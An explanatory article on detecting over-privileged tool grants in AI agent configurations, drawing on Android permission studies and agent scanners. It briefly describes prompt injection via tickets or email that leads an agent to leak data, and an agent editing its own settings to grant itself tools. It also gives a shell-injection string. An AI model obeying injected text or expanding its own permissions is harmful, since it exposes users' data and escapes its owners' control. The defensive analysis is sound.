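# Detecting excessive tool permissions in AI agent configurations before deployment

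## What does an agent configuration grant, and when is a grant excessive?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, choosing its steps as it goes. A tool may search a database, send a message, edit a file or run a command. The agent's configuration consists of the files and account settings that determine which tools the model can call and which accounts those tools can use. Configurations often allow more than the job needs. A ready-made tool may include functions that nobody asked for, or a permission may remain after the feature that needed it is gone. Security engineers call this over-privilege, or excess. To detect it before deployment, a reviewer or a program checks the configuration, and the policies and code behind it, for permissions that the agent has but does not need.

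The standard for judging whether a grant is excessive is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage a program can do when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. They also noted that when fewer programs hold a privilege, auditors have fewer to examine after it is misused. To apply the principle to an agent, a reviewer has to establish what privileges the agent holds and which ones its job requires, and the configuration file alone is rarely enough to establish either.

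### Where to find the grants

The most visible grants are in the settings of the host, the application that runs the model and passes on its tool calls. A tool grant is an entry in these settings that lets the agent call a tool, with or without asking a person first. Some tools are built into the host, and the most powerful of these is usually a shell, which accepts any command the operating system will run.

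Other tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, *MCP-38*, 2026). The host's settings may contain only a server's address or the command that starts it, because the server supplies the list of tools. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a server asked for its list returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The list may change over time, and it may depend on the permissions of whoever requests it. A reviewer therefore cannot tell what a server can do from the settings file alone, and querying the server from a personal account may return a different list from the one the agent will get in production.

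A tool definition can also carry annotations, which are labels the server's developer uses to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Every annotation is a hint, though it is easy to mistake for a permission (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so the host must not trust labels from a server it has no reason to trust. If the developer leaves the labels out, the host should assume that the tool can change things, destroy them and reach the outside world. Many servers ship without labels, so this assumption also covers many harmless tools.

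A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows with the authority it already has. The header of its main file may contain a list of allowed tools. Pandey, Singh and colleagues explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) that this list pre-approves the named tools but leaves every other tool callable. In at least one major agent, pre-approval removes the confirmation prompt. Few skills include the list. Of 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could parse, only 770 declared any tools, and the field has no term for access to credentials. A skill adds no privileges to the session that loads it, but it instructs the agent to use privileges the session already has. A reviewer has to read the instructions and scripts to learn which ones.

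The remaining grants lie mostly outside the agent's own files. A connector links the agent to an outside service such as email, chat or a database, usually with a stored token that the service accepts in place of a password. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading messages, and the service keeps the record of them. Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), servers should tell clients which scopes they require. This helps a reviewer, but developers request scopes for all of a server's functions, and the agent's job may use only one of them.

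The risk from a token also depends on where it is stored. Shen and colleagues list environment variables, configuration files, memory and secret stores as the usual places, and note that MCP servers often run with the privileges of the user who hosts them. A compromised agent can then reach any credential that user can access. The operating-system account that runs the agent sets the outer limit on the files it can open and the commands it can run.

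### Granted, reachable and required

An exact definition of excess uses three sets. The granted set, G, is everything the agent's tools and credentials allow it to do. The reachable set, C, is the part of G that the available tools can exercise. The required set, R, contains the permissions the agent's assigned work needs. Over-privilege is G \ R, the permissions in G but not in R.

For an agent that can do its job, R lies inside C and C lies inside G, and the excess divides into two parts with no overlap:

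G \ R = (G \ C) ∪ (C \ R)

G \ C contains grants that no tool can exercise, such as a token scope for which the agent has no matching function. C \ R contains grants that the tools can exercise but the job does not need. The formula depends on R being a subset of C. If the job needs a granted permission that no tool can use, that permission is in G \ C but is not excessive, and the remedy is to add a tool.

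A checker can find G \ C without information about the agent's purpose. It lists the permissions on each credential and the calls that the tools' code can make. It then looks up each call in a permission map, a table of the permissions that each program call needs, and subtracts the permissions it finds from those on the credential. Mistakes come from an incomplete list of tools or an inaccurate map, and an engineer can in principle fix both by reading more code.

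Code alone does not determine C \ R, because the excess also depends on the agent's task. The same tools and token might suit an agent that merges duplicate tickets but be far too much for one that only reads them. If the owner rewrites the agent's assignment, the excess changes even though the permissions stay the same. The problem is smaller for a conventional program because its code largely defines its job. For example, a program written to read tickets contains no function call that deletes them. An agent's tools are general, and the model chooses among them at runtime, so the code shows only what the agent could do. Somebody has to state what the work requires, or a checker has to infer it from task descriptions and records of use.

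C belongs to the agent as a whole because, as Shen and colleagues point out, an attacker who manipulates the model gains the union of all its tools' capabilities. Some combinations are also more dangerous than the individual capabilities. G can grow if whoever holds the permissions can also change them. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user named O'Hara. To determine whether O'Hara could get at a certain file, an auditor has to ask whether O'Hara has access, can change the file's access rules, or can change who may change those rules. The same questions apply to an agent that can edit its own settings file, because it could write itself a new tool grant and use it in the next session.

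### Nine grants for a job that needs two

A hypothetical agent reads a company's support tickets every day, summarises them and posts the summary to one chat channel. Its developer built it from a ticketing connector, a chat connector, an MCP server for files and the host's shell. The host's settings file is outside the home directory, where the agent cannot edit it. The agent has nine grants.

| Grant | Where the record sits | Dedicated tool | Needed? |
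|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Scope on the ticketing token | Ticket search | Yes |
| Write to tickets | Scope on the ticketing token | Ticket update | No |
| Delete tickets | Scope on the ticketing token | None | No |
| Post to the summary channel | Scope on the chat token | Post message | Yes |
| Post elsewhere in chat | Scope on the chat token | Post message | No |
| Read chat history | Scope on the chat token | Read history | No |
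| Read the home directory | File server's settings | Read file | No |
| Write to the home directory | File server's settings | Write file | No |
| Run shell commands | Host's settings | Shell | No |

The job needs two of these grants, so seven are excess. Suppose first that the shell cannot use the ticketing token. Eight grants are then reachable, and ticket deletion is the only grant in G \ C. The token has the deletion scope but the connector has no function for it, so comparing scopes with code shows that the grant is unused. The other six excess grants are in C \ R. The comparison does not flag them because each has a working tool that uses it.

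Now suppose the developer keeps the ticketing token in an environment variable that the shell can read. One command can then send the ticketing service a delete request with the token attached, so deletion is reachable even though nobody added a tool or a scope. C now equals G, so G \ C is empty and the comparison reveals nothing, but the agent still has the same seven surplus grants and can now use all of them.

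The case is probably common. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the 6,309 skill listings they examined could run shell commands. Their figure comes from a language model's reading of each skill's files and describes what the skills can do, so it does not show how many real agents keep a token where the shell can reach it. It does suggest that a reviewer should check for a shell before trusting any list of unused scopes. The shell also makes "nine" a poor measure of exposure, because one line in the settings covers every command the operating-system account can run.

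### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

Practitioners usually call this problem excessive agency. The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a language model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damaging actions, and traces it to three root causes.

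Excessive functionality means the tools can do more than the work needs. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer who wants an agent to read documents picks a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. In another, the agent can still use a tool that the team tried during development and then replaced. Excessive permissions means the tools have more access than they need to the systems behind them. A tool meant to read data may connect to the database under an identity that can also insert, update and delete, or a tool meant for one user's files may log in with an account that can open everyone's. Excessive autonomy means the agent takes high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming them.

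In an example from the same entry, an assistant summarises a person's incoming email, and the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends an email that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP offers a remedy for each cause: a plugin that can only read mail, a token with a read-only scope, or a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send". The read-only plugin shrinks C, and the read-only token shrinks G as well. The review rule changes neither, since the assistant can still send mail once a person agrees. Excessive autonomy is therefore a separate defect from over-privilege, and an agent whose grants match its job exactly can still have it. The ticket agent would have it, for example, if it posted summaries of confidential complaints without anyone reviewing them first.

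Removing a tool does not remove the permission it used. If the ticket agent's developer removes the ticket-update tool but leaves the token unchanged, the write scope moves from C \ R to G \ C. It looks harmless there, but a shell that can read the token makes it reachable again. Removing the scope at the ticketing service blocks access through both the tool and the shell. OWASP similarly recommends limiting the permissions of the identity that a tool uses to connect to a database, and avoiding open-ended tools such as shells where a narrower one would do. Some services make it easy to choose narrower access. GitHub has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on, according to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, though many of the others presumably need to write.

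Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list to third in the August 2026 edition, with the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The new edition weighed practitioners' rankings against thousands of recorded incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Bargury co-founded the agent-security company Zenity, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The ranking covers the whole category, so it does not show how much of the trouble came from excessive permissions and how much from missing confirmation.

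### What over-privilege is not

Three other problems appear in the same reviews but need different fixes. One is a software flaw. In 2025 researchers disclosed a defect in mcp-remote, a package for connecting to MCP servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine by supplying a crafted web address during login. Shen and colleagues rightly classify this kind of command injection separately from excessive permissions, since the defect can be removed only by correcting the package, not by reducing the agent's grants. The two categories can overlap, however. A tool that should run one specific command but fails to block others has a coding error, yet OWASP counts it as excessive functionality. Such a flaw enlarges C beyond what the configuration's author wrote down.

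A tool is malicious when its author intends harm, for example by hiding instructions to the model in the tool's description or having it copy data to the author's server. Pandey and colleagues scored intent and capability separately for the same set of skills. About seven in ten listings had at least one elevated capability, such as running commands or reaching credentials, while one in twenty was judged suspicious or malicious. These proportions are rough because the researchers excluded the most popular and the unused skills and reported no precision for their verdicts, but the gap is too wide for the two scores to be measuring the same thing. A search for malice would therefore let through most skills with elevated capabilities. Those capabilities aren't necessarily excessive, since a skill for deploying software may well need a shell.

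The third problem is the model's own bad judgement. A model may invent a fact and act on it, or follow a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Support tickets can easily contain such text because strangers write them. Over-privilege increases the harm these errors can do, though it doesn't cause them. With all nine grants, a planted ticket could lead the agent to read private files and post them in another channel. With only the two it needs, the same ticket could still corrupt the summary or show a customer's details to the wrong colleagues, because least privilege doesn't prevent the misuse of permissions the job requires.

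Reviewers can look for excessive grants through static inspection or dynamic testing. Static inspection means reading configuration, policies, tool descriptions and code without running them. Dynamic testing means running the agent or its tools in a controlled setting and recording what they do. A check's precision is the share of its reported findings that are correct, and its recall is the share of real problems that it reports.

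The ticket agent shows why a checker's owner needs both precision and recall. When the shell cannot use the token, the comparison of scopes with code correctly reports one of the seven excessive grants, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 14%. A crude checker that flagged all nine grants would have a recall of 100% and a precision of seven in nine, or 78%, but following its advice would remove the agent's access to tickets. When the shell can use the token, the comparison reports nothing, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. An owner could easily conclude from the empty report that no grant is excessive.

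## What did studies of phone apps and connected services find about over-privilege?

Much of what researchers know about measuring over-privilege comes from Android phone apps. Each app has a manifest, a file in which its developer lists the permissions the app requests, such as access to the camera or the phone's location. Android refuses a protected action if the app lacks the permission for it. Researchers can therefore compare the permissions in the manifest with what the app's code can do with them. Five research teams did this between 2011 and 2021, and the share of apps they found with excess permissions ranged from 13% to 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they measured.

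### The subtraction, step by step

All five teams compared grants with code, as described earlier. They built or borrowed a permission map, used it to look up which permissions the calls in an app's code need, and subtracted those from the permissions listed in the manifest.

Bartel, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework*, write this as a multiplication of tables of ones and zeros. Their small example has four calls and three permissions. With names added for illustration, the map M looks like this:

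| Call | Camera | Location | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the camera | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a photo | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw a button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the position | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an app makes the first three calls and never reads the position. Its calls form the row (1, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying this row by the map, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, gives the permissions the app needs:

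(1, 1, 1, 0) × M = (1, 0, 0)

The app needs the camera and nothing else. If its manifest requests camera and location, the location permission is excess.

Missing entries in the map cause false alarms, and surplus entries hide excess permissions. In the example, if the map omits the permission check behind both camera calls, the product becomes (0, 0, 0), and the checker wrongly reports the camera permission as unnecessary. A developer who then removed it would break the app. If the map instead wrongly lists location as a requirement for drawing a button, the product becomes (1, 1, 0), and the checker reports nothing, although the location permission is still excess. The list of calls can be wrong in the same two ways, because a checker may overlook a call or count code that never runs.

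The subtraction finds only G \ C, but for a phone app this is usually close to G \ R because the app's code largely defines its job.

### A map built by testing

The documentation for Android 2.2, released in 2010, was too incomplete to show which permissions an app needed. It listed permission requirements for only 78 methods, the named operations that a program can call. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, instead mapped methods to permissions by experiment. They modified a copy of Android to log every permission check, then called as many methods as they could and recorded which checks each call triggered.

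An automatic test generator that feeds the results of some methods into others could test 60% of the methods. It failed on methods that needed a specific input or had to be called after another method. The researchers then wrote a second generator whose tests a person could edit, which raised the figure to 85%. To confirm each entry in the permission map, they ran the test with and without the permission. The entry was right if the call failed without the permission and succeeded with it. The finished map covered 1,259 methods with permission checks, about sixteen times as many as the 78 in the documentation, and contradicted the documentation on six of those 78.

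The researchers then wrote Stowaway, a program that finds the calls in a compiled app and subtracts the permissions those calls need from the ones the app requests. The main obstacle was reflection, in which a program works out the name of a method while running and then calls it, so the name may not appear in the code. 61% of the apps used reflection, often for harmless reasons such as coping with differences between Android versions. Stowaway usually worked out the names by following pieces of text through the code, but 105 of 900 apps still contained reflective calls it could not resolve.

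The study covered 940 apps, most of them popular. The researchers checked 40 by hand. Stowaway had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in 18 of those 40, and three of the reports were wrong, so its precision was 93%. All three errors came from gaps in the map. Two apps ran shell commands that needed a permission, and one displayed a web page that requested the phone's location.

Among the other 900 apps, Stowaway flagged 323, or 36%. The rate was 33% for apps whose reflective calls it could handle, and 53% for the rest. Felt and colleagues suspect that the higher rate reflects both more false alarms and more mistakes by developers of complicated apps. They lower the 33% to 30% to allow for false alarms, but this correction is rough because it applies an error rate for individual permissions to a count of apps. Other errors lower the estimate, because Stowaway sometimes treated an unneeded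 permission as needed. It counted code that never runs, and it assumed that an app might perform any operation on a database it referenced. Nobody measured its recall. It is fair to say that about a third of popular apps at that time were over-privileged, though the true share could well be higher.

Of the over-privileged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. The causes were mostly confusion. Developers requested permissions whose names sounded relevant, copied wrong advice from message boards, or left in a permission they had used only for testing. Many misunderstood delegation between apps. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, and only the camera app needs the permission for that. Developers also had an incentive to request permissions before they needed them, because an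 app would not update automatically if its new version requested more permissions than the old one.

### Maps built from source code

A permission map built by testing leaves out whatever the tests failed to reach, and much of the manual work has to be repeated for each new version of Android. *PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) extracted the map from Android's source code instead. The tool builds a call graph, which shows which methods can call which others, and follows it backwards from each permission check to find the methods through which an app could reach that check. For Android 2.2 this gave 17,218 entries, nearly fourteen times as many as Stowaway's map.

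PScout's larger map hardly changed the result. Of the same 1,260 apps, it flagged 543 and Stowaway's map flagged 564. Most of the additional entries were for undocumented methods, which few apps call. A map's size is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, since an error matters only if real programs call the method concerned. PScout counts a permission as required if a method checks it under any circumstances, so it can miss excess permissions. Au and colleagues estimate that at most 20 (7%) of the 292 entries the apps used were wrong.

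Building a usable call graph required detailed knowledge of Android. Bartel and colleagues first ran a standard analysis that assumes a call may reach any variant of the method it names. The analysis took more than a week, and in its results 36% of Android's 50,029 callable methods each required over 100 of the 166 existing permissions. The main problem was the channel through which apps send requests to system services. Every request goes through the same few methods, with a number to identify the operation. Without that number, an analysis has to treat every operation of every service as reachable. With these results, an app that called just one of the affected methods would appear to need most of Android's permissions, and a checker would find almost no excess.

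A more precise analysis, which tracks the objects that each variable can hold, failed in the opposite direction. It ignores any call on a variable that looks empty. Most Android methods can be called only on an object, and nothing in the code under analysis had created those objects, so the tool discarded 96% of the methods it was meant to examine. The analysis also didn't cover the start-up code in which Android creates its system services, so it couldn't trace a method to the service that checks the permission. A map this incomplete would make nearly every permission look unnecessary. The researchers got sensible results only after they connected each request directly to its operation, supplied the missing objects, simulated the creation of the services and removed the code that draws windows on the screen. The repaired analysis took 11 hours and found 532 methods that need at least one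 permission.

Bartel and colleagues compared their static analysis with Stowaway's map, which was built by testing, on 671 methods. The two gave the same permissions for 552 methods, and static analysis found at least one more permission for each of the other 119. Some of the additions were real requirements that testing had missed. For example, one method needs permission to read the phone's state only when it is passed the voicemail number, which no test had tried. Other additions came from code that was irrelevant in practice. They therefore recommend using both kinds of map to bound the amount of over-privilege. Testing gives the higher estimate because it tends to miss requirements, and static analysis gives the lower one because it tends to add them.

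Their own survey of apps produced the lowest rates of the five studies. They found unused permissions in 124 of 679 apps from the official market (18%) and 94 of 742 from an alternative market (13%). Before counting, they discarded every app that used reflection or loaded code while running, which removed two-thirds of the official sample. Their map also leaves out eight permissions that Android checks outside its Java code, including the camera and internet permissions.

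### Why the figures run from 13% to 96%

Later studies reported much higher rates. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Google Play*, collected apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese app stores in August 2017 and checked them with a PScout map for Android 5.1.1. About 65% of the Google Play apps were over-privileged, compared with roughly 82% of the apps in the Chinese stores and more than 95% in two of those stores.

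Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *NATIDROID*, tested two newer maps, Axplorer and Arcade, on more than 10,000 apps. Both maps flagged about 96% of the apps as over-privileged. Li and colleagues suspected the maps were at fault, because they were built by analysing only Android's Java code. Some permission checks are in native code, which is written in C and C++ and handles hardware such as the camera and microphone. In one of their examples, an app plays online audio by passing a web address to Android's media player. The Java code contains no permission check, but the native code beneath it checks for the internet permission when the address starts with "http". Both maps lacked that entry and wrongly reported the app's internet permission as unnecessary.

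NatiDroid, a tool that follows calls from Java into native code, found 449 to 464 methods, depending on the Android version, whose native permission checks the earlier maps had missed. Under either map, about 71% of the Google Play apps had at least one permission wrongly flagged as unnecessary, and more than four-fifths of those flags concerned the internet permission. PScout's developers had avoided part of this problem by analyzing four native permissions by hand.

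The correction is smaller than one might expect from the 71%. Adding the native checks lowered the average number of unneeded permissions per Google Play app from 6.88 to 6.03 with Arcade's map and from 4.36 to 3.52 with Axplorer's. These averages can't be converted into a corrected share of over-privileged apps, since an app with six permissions flagged as unneeded is still over-privileged after one flag is removed. The averages from the two maps differ by about 2.5 permissions per app, about three times the correction.

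Even the corrected maps may have gaps. Felt and colleagues had pointed out that the Linux kernel enforces the internet permission when an app opens a network connection directly, and NatiDroid only reads code above the kernel. Li and colleagues inspected 100 apps by hand and found no remaining false flags. But the inspectors mostly judged each app's calls against the same maps, so the inspection tested how the tool reads apps better than it tested the maps.

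| Study | Apps checked | Source of the map | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | 900, mostly popular, from 2010 | Testing | 36% |
| Au and colleagues | 1,260 from the official market | Java source code | 43% |
| Au and colleagues | The same 1,260 | Stowaway's tests | 45% |
| Bartel and colleagues | 679 official and 742 alternative, none with reflection | Java source code | 18% and 13% |
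| Wang and colleagues | Google Play and 16 Chinese stores, 2017 | PScout, Android 5.1.1 | 65% and 82% |
| Li and colleagues | About 10,400, mostly from Google Play | Axplorer and Arcade | 96% with each |

Few of these rows differ in only one respect, but the two for Au and colleagues use the same apps and extracted calls, so the two-point difference between them is due to the map. Stowaway's map flagged 36% of one collection of apps and 45% of another, a difference that must come from the choice of apps and the way each team extracted their calls. Au and colleagues warn against reading their rates as absolute because their extraction missed some reflective calls.

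The comparison between Google Play and the Chinese stores uses the same date and permission map for both, so it is probably the best evidence that developers in different markets behave differently. However, Wang and colleagues' checker could not handle reflection or code loaded at run time, and one of the Chinese stores requires developers to scramble their code with the store's own tool before upload. If scrambling hides calls from the checker, the permissions for those calls look unused, which could make over-privilege in that store seem more common than it is.

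The studies agree that over-privilege is common and that the typical app has only a few unneeded permissions. Over-privilege may well have become more common between 2011 and 2017, but the rise from a third to 65% doesn't establish a trend, because the sample, the map and the treatment of reflection all changed too. The 96% is an even weaker estimate of how common over-privilege is, because many of the flags behind it were false.

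### Platforms that grant too much

All these figures count whole permissions. If an app makes one call that needs a permission, the subtraction counts the whole permission as required, even when it allows far more than that call. Felt and colleagues found a Bluetooth method that only returns information but requires the permission for changing Bluetooth settings. An app that uses this method has no excess permissions by the classic measure, yet it can do things its developer never wanted. The developer can't fix this because Android offers no narrower permission.

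In 2016, *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, by Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, examined 499 apps for SmartThings, a Samsung-owned platform on which outside developers write small programs to control locks, ovens and alarms. Its permissions, called capabilities, each bundle several commands and readings. The capability for locks covers both locking and unlocking, so an app that locks the door automatically at night can also unlock it. The researchers found that 55% of the apps requested capabilities that included commands or readings their code didn't use.

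The platform also gave an app every capability of any device the user let it use, whatever the app had requested. An app that requested only battery monitoring for a door lock could also open the lock and set new entry codes. As a result, 42% of the apps held capabilities that they had neither requested nor used. To show the danger, the researchers built a battery monitor that captured a lock's entry codes as the user programmed them and sent them out by text message.

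A checker that read only the requests would have missed all of this second kind of excess. The Android method works because an app's manifest is a reasonable record of what the system will grant. On SmartThings, what an app requested differed from what it was granted, so a checker had to start from the grant. It also needed a complete list of the commands in each capability. The documentation listed 66 commands, but the researchers found 93 by studying the traffic between the platform's servers and its programming website.

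Fernandes and colleagues attributed most over-privilege to the platform's design, whereas the Android study attributed it to developers' confusion. Better documentation helps a developer who requests the wrong permission, but only the platform's owner can split a capability that is too broad. Splitting it late is also awkward because apps may already depend on the extra access. By the time of the study, 68 apps were providing extra features through capabilities they had never requested, and stricter enforcement would presumably have broken those features.

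A similar problem affects services that act on a user's behalf across many accounts. IFTTT ("If This Then That") runs rules such as "if smoke is detected, turn off my oven". By 2018 it had 11 million users, 54 million rules and links to more than 500 services, according to *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018). Users connect their accounts, and IFTTT stores a token for each. An attacker who broke into IFTTT could use the tokens to carry out actions even if no user had written a rule for them. The researchers studied popular services and found tokens that allowed more than they should, which would make such a break-in worse.

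Researchers proposed replacing broad tokens with tokens for individual rules, each valid for one specific call. The service receiving the call would also require proof that the triggering event had recently happened. If a rule turns off the oven when a smoke alarm sounds, a stolen token could only turn off the oven, and only after a recent alarm. The design depends on having a written rule, which names the trigger and action and so shows which permissions are needed.

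### From apps to agents

An agent's connectors are more like IFTTT's than like a phone app's manifest, because the agent holds stored tokens for outside accounts and the services determine what those tokens allow. The SmartThings result applies directly to agents, since a checker that reads only the host's settings will underestimate the granted set if they describe a connector as read-only but its token can also write. A checker also can't recommend a narrower scope than the service offers. If a chat service had a single scope for posting in every channel, the ticket agent from the earlier example would need that scope even to post in one.

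Mapping calls to permissions is harder for agents than for Android. Android is one system with one permission scheme, and it still took several research teams a decade to work out which calls need which permissions. An agent may use a ticketing service, a chat service and a code host, each with its own scopes and documentation. Someone has to build a map for each service and keep it current. As on Android, a missing entry will lead the owner to remove a scope the agent needs, and a surplus entry will leave an unneeded scope in place.

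The assumption that a program's job can be read from its code doesn't carry over to agents. A conventional program for the ticket job would contain one call to search tickets and one to post a message, so the subtraction would expose its unneeded scopes for changing tickets, deleting them and reading chat history. For the ticket agent, it exposed only the deletion scope. An empty report from a good checker means that a phone app's developer requested roughly what the app uses, but for an agent it means only that some tool could use each permission.

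Choices made at run time also affect the list of calls. Reflection was the hardest part of analysing phone apps because the method's name might not exist until the program ran. Bartel and colleagues could leave out apps that used it, but agents normally choose their calls at run time. An agent's tool list limits which functions the model can call, but the model writes their inputs as it goes. This may not matter much for a narrow tool, since a function that searches tickets needs the same scope whatever the search terms. It matters a great deal for a shell, because the permissions depend on the command. Shell commands caused two of Stowaway's three false alarms, but a researcher could find those commands by reading the apps' code. An agent's code does not contain the command, because the model writes it after reading the ticket.

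## How does a scanner turn agent files into findings?

Researchers checked phone apps for permissions that no code used, but scanners for agent files mostly look for entries that would be risky in almost any agent, such as an unrestricted shell, a file server with access to a whole home directory, or a password in a settings file. This approach needs no permission map and no knowledge of the agent's job. But a finding only shows that a grant is broad or dangerous, so a person still has to decide whether it is excessive.

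A scanner lists the files, parses each format, resolves defaults and overrides, translates the entries into capabilities, applies rules, and then scores and reports the results. An error in an early step carries through to the report, where it is hard to spot.

### From files to capabilities

Many of the files that shape an agent are outside its project folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads skills from the organisation's managed settings, the user's home directory, the project and any installed plugins. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, when skills share a name, an organisation's skill replaces a personal one, and a personal skill replaces the project's. A scanner that reads only the project folder may therefore check one set of instructions while the agent follows another. Skills in a subfolder load only when the agent first reads or edits a file there,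 so the set of loaded skills also depends on which files the agent uses. It makes sense to run the scanner on the machine and account that the agent will use.

Parsing turns a file into a structure that a program can query. A settings file becomes a set of names and values. Python code becomes a syntax tree, which lets the scanner distinguish a function call from the function's name in a comment. Instructions in a skill have no such structure, so scanners usually search them for words and phrases.

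The scanner then has to work out how the entries combine. In Claude Code, a permission rule can allow a tool, require a prompt for it (an "ask" rule) or deny it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is (Anthropic). An allow rule only removes the prompt, and a tool without any rule usually remains available if a person approves the call. A scanner that counts only the tools on the allow list will therefore underestimate what the agent can use.

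Rules can also come from several files. Anthropic explains that the project's file overrides the user's for most settings, but permission rules from all the files merge. Suppose the ticket agent's project file allows only ticket search, and the user's file allows the shell. Both rules apply, so a scanner that let the project file override the user's would wrongly report that the agent needs approval for every shell command.

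Individual entries can mean more or less than they appear to. In these examples from Claude Code's allow list, "Bash" is the name of the shell tool:

| Entry | What it appears to approve | What it approves |
|---|---|---|
| `*` | Every tool | Nothing, because the host skips the rule |
| `Bash(find *)` | Every use of the file-search program `find`, which can also run commands and delete files | Searches, but not running commands or deleting files |
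| `Bash(devbox run *)` | One development tool | Any command passed to that tool, including one that deletes files |

Misreading the first two entries causes false alarms, and misreading the third makes the scanner miss a shell. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, removed 62 findings after discovering that their scanner had misread `find` entries. A second program they had written to check the scanner had made the same mistake.

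Deny rules need similar care because they can miss variants of a command. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` blocks the usual way of publishing code, but not the same command with an option before "push". Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A scanner should therefore include code publishing in the granted set even when it finds the rule.

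Resolved entries still name particular products and functions, so the scanner translates them into a common vocabulary, such as "read files" or "run commands". One rule can then cover many tools. SkillFortify, the scanner described in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), searches a skill's text for keywords and turns each match into a resource and an access level. For example, a phrase about writing files becomes "file system, write". SkillFortify deliberately assigns the highest access that any operation of that kind could need.

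This caution affects the two parts of excess differently. Suppose the ticket agent had no update tool, but the scanner assumed that ticket search could also write. The scanner would falsely report that the search tool can write, and it would miss the token's unused write scope, as it would with a surplus entry in a permission map. Caution about access levels also doesn't help if the keyword search finds nothing. For example, an instruction to "tidy up the old tickets" might lead an agent to delete them, but it contains no obvious word for deletion.

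### The ticket agent's findings

The ticket agent has nine grants, and seven tools cover eight of them. One tool covers two grants because it can post both to the summary channel and elsewhere in chat. The ninth grant, deleting tickets, has no dedicated tool. Suppose a simple scanner has correctly listed and translated the tools and applies three rules. It reports a tool that can run any command as high severity, file access to a whole home directory as medium, and a tool that can change something in an outside service as low.

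| Tool | Capability | Finding | Needed for the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Read tickets | None | Yes |
| Ticket update | Change tickets | Low | No |
| Post message | Post in any channel | Low | Yes, in one channel |
| Read history | Read chat | None | No |
| Read file | Read the home directory | Medium | No |
| Write file | Write to the home directory | Medium | No |
| Shell | Run any command | High | No |

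If the owner treats each of the five findings as advice to remove the tool, four are right and one would break the agent, which gives a precision of 80%. The correct findings cover four of the seven excess grants, for a recall of 57%. The scanner misses access to the chat history because it has no rule for reading chat. It misses ticket deletion because the ticketing service records that scope and the agent's files do not.

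The remaining miss is permission to post elsewhere in chat. Rewording the low finding on the message tool to recommend limiting the tool to one channel would fix this, and the owner could follow the advice safely. All five findings would then be correct, and recall would rise to five in seven, or 71%.

Scoring can easily lose information. With weights of five for high, three for medium and one for low, the ticket agent scores 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 13. An agent with no shell and thirteen tools that each post to some service would also score 13, although a shell is usually much more dangerous. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) presents a scanner for malicious skills that avoids a single static score for a similar reason. The scanner keeps the severity and origin of each static finding and passes them to a later stage that also considers the skill's context and its behaviour when run. A permission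 reviewer needs the same detail, because they must know which entry created a grant to remove it.

### Agent Audit

Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) is a fuller example of a rule-based scanner. Its four components separately examine Python code, stored secrets, MCP configurations and operating-system privileges. The scanner then applies a common set of 57 rules to their results. It processes about 25,000 lines of Python per second, so a team can run it on every code change.

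The code component starts by finding the tools. Agent frameworks usually mark a function as a tool with a line such as `@tool` above it, and Agent Audit recognises twelve such patterns. It gives a problem inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90 and a problem in an ordinary function 0.55, because a model may write the tool's inputs after reading text from untrusted sources.

The scanner then traces where those inputs go. Suppose the ticket agent's developer writes a tool to search old tickets:

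```python
@tool
def search_archive(words):
    command = "grep -r " + words + " /srv/tickets"
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The tool is supposed to search one folder, but the last line passes the search text to a shell, so a search for `x; rm -rf ~ #` would try to delete the home directory. Agent Audit first marks the parameter `words` as untrusted. It then follows the value into `command`, looks for code that makes it safe, and checks whether it reaches a dangerous operation. Here it reaches `subprocess.run`, which starts another program, so the scanner reports a problem. The flaw affects permissions because it lets a search tool run arbitrary shell commands, which enlarges the reachable set.

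Agent Audit traces values only within a single function. If the developer moved the last line into a helper function and called that from the tool, the danger would be the same, but Agent Audit could not follow the value into the helper. This is a serious limit, since programmers routinely split code this way.

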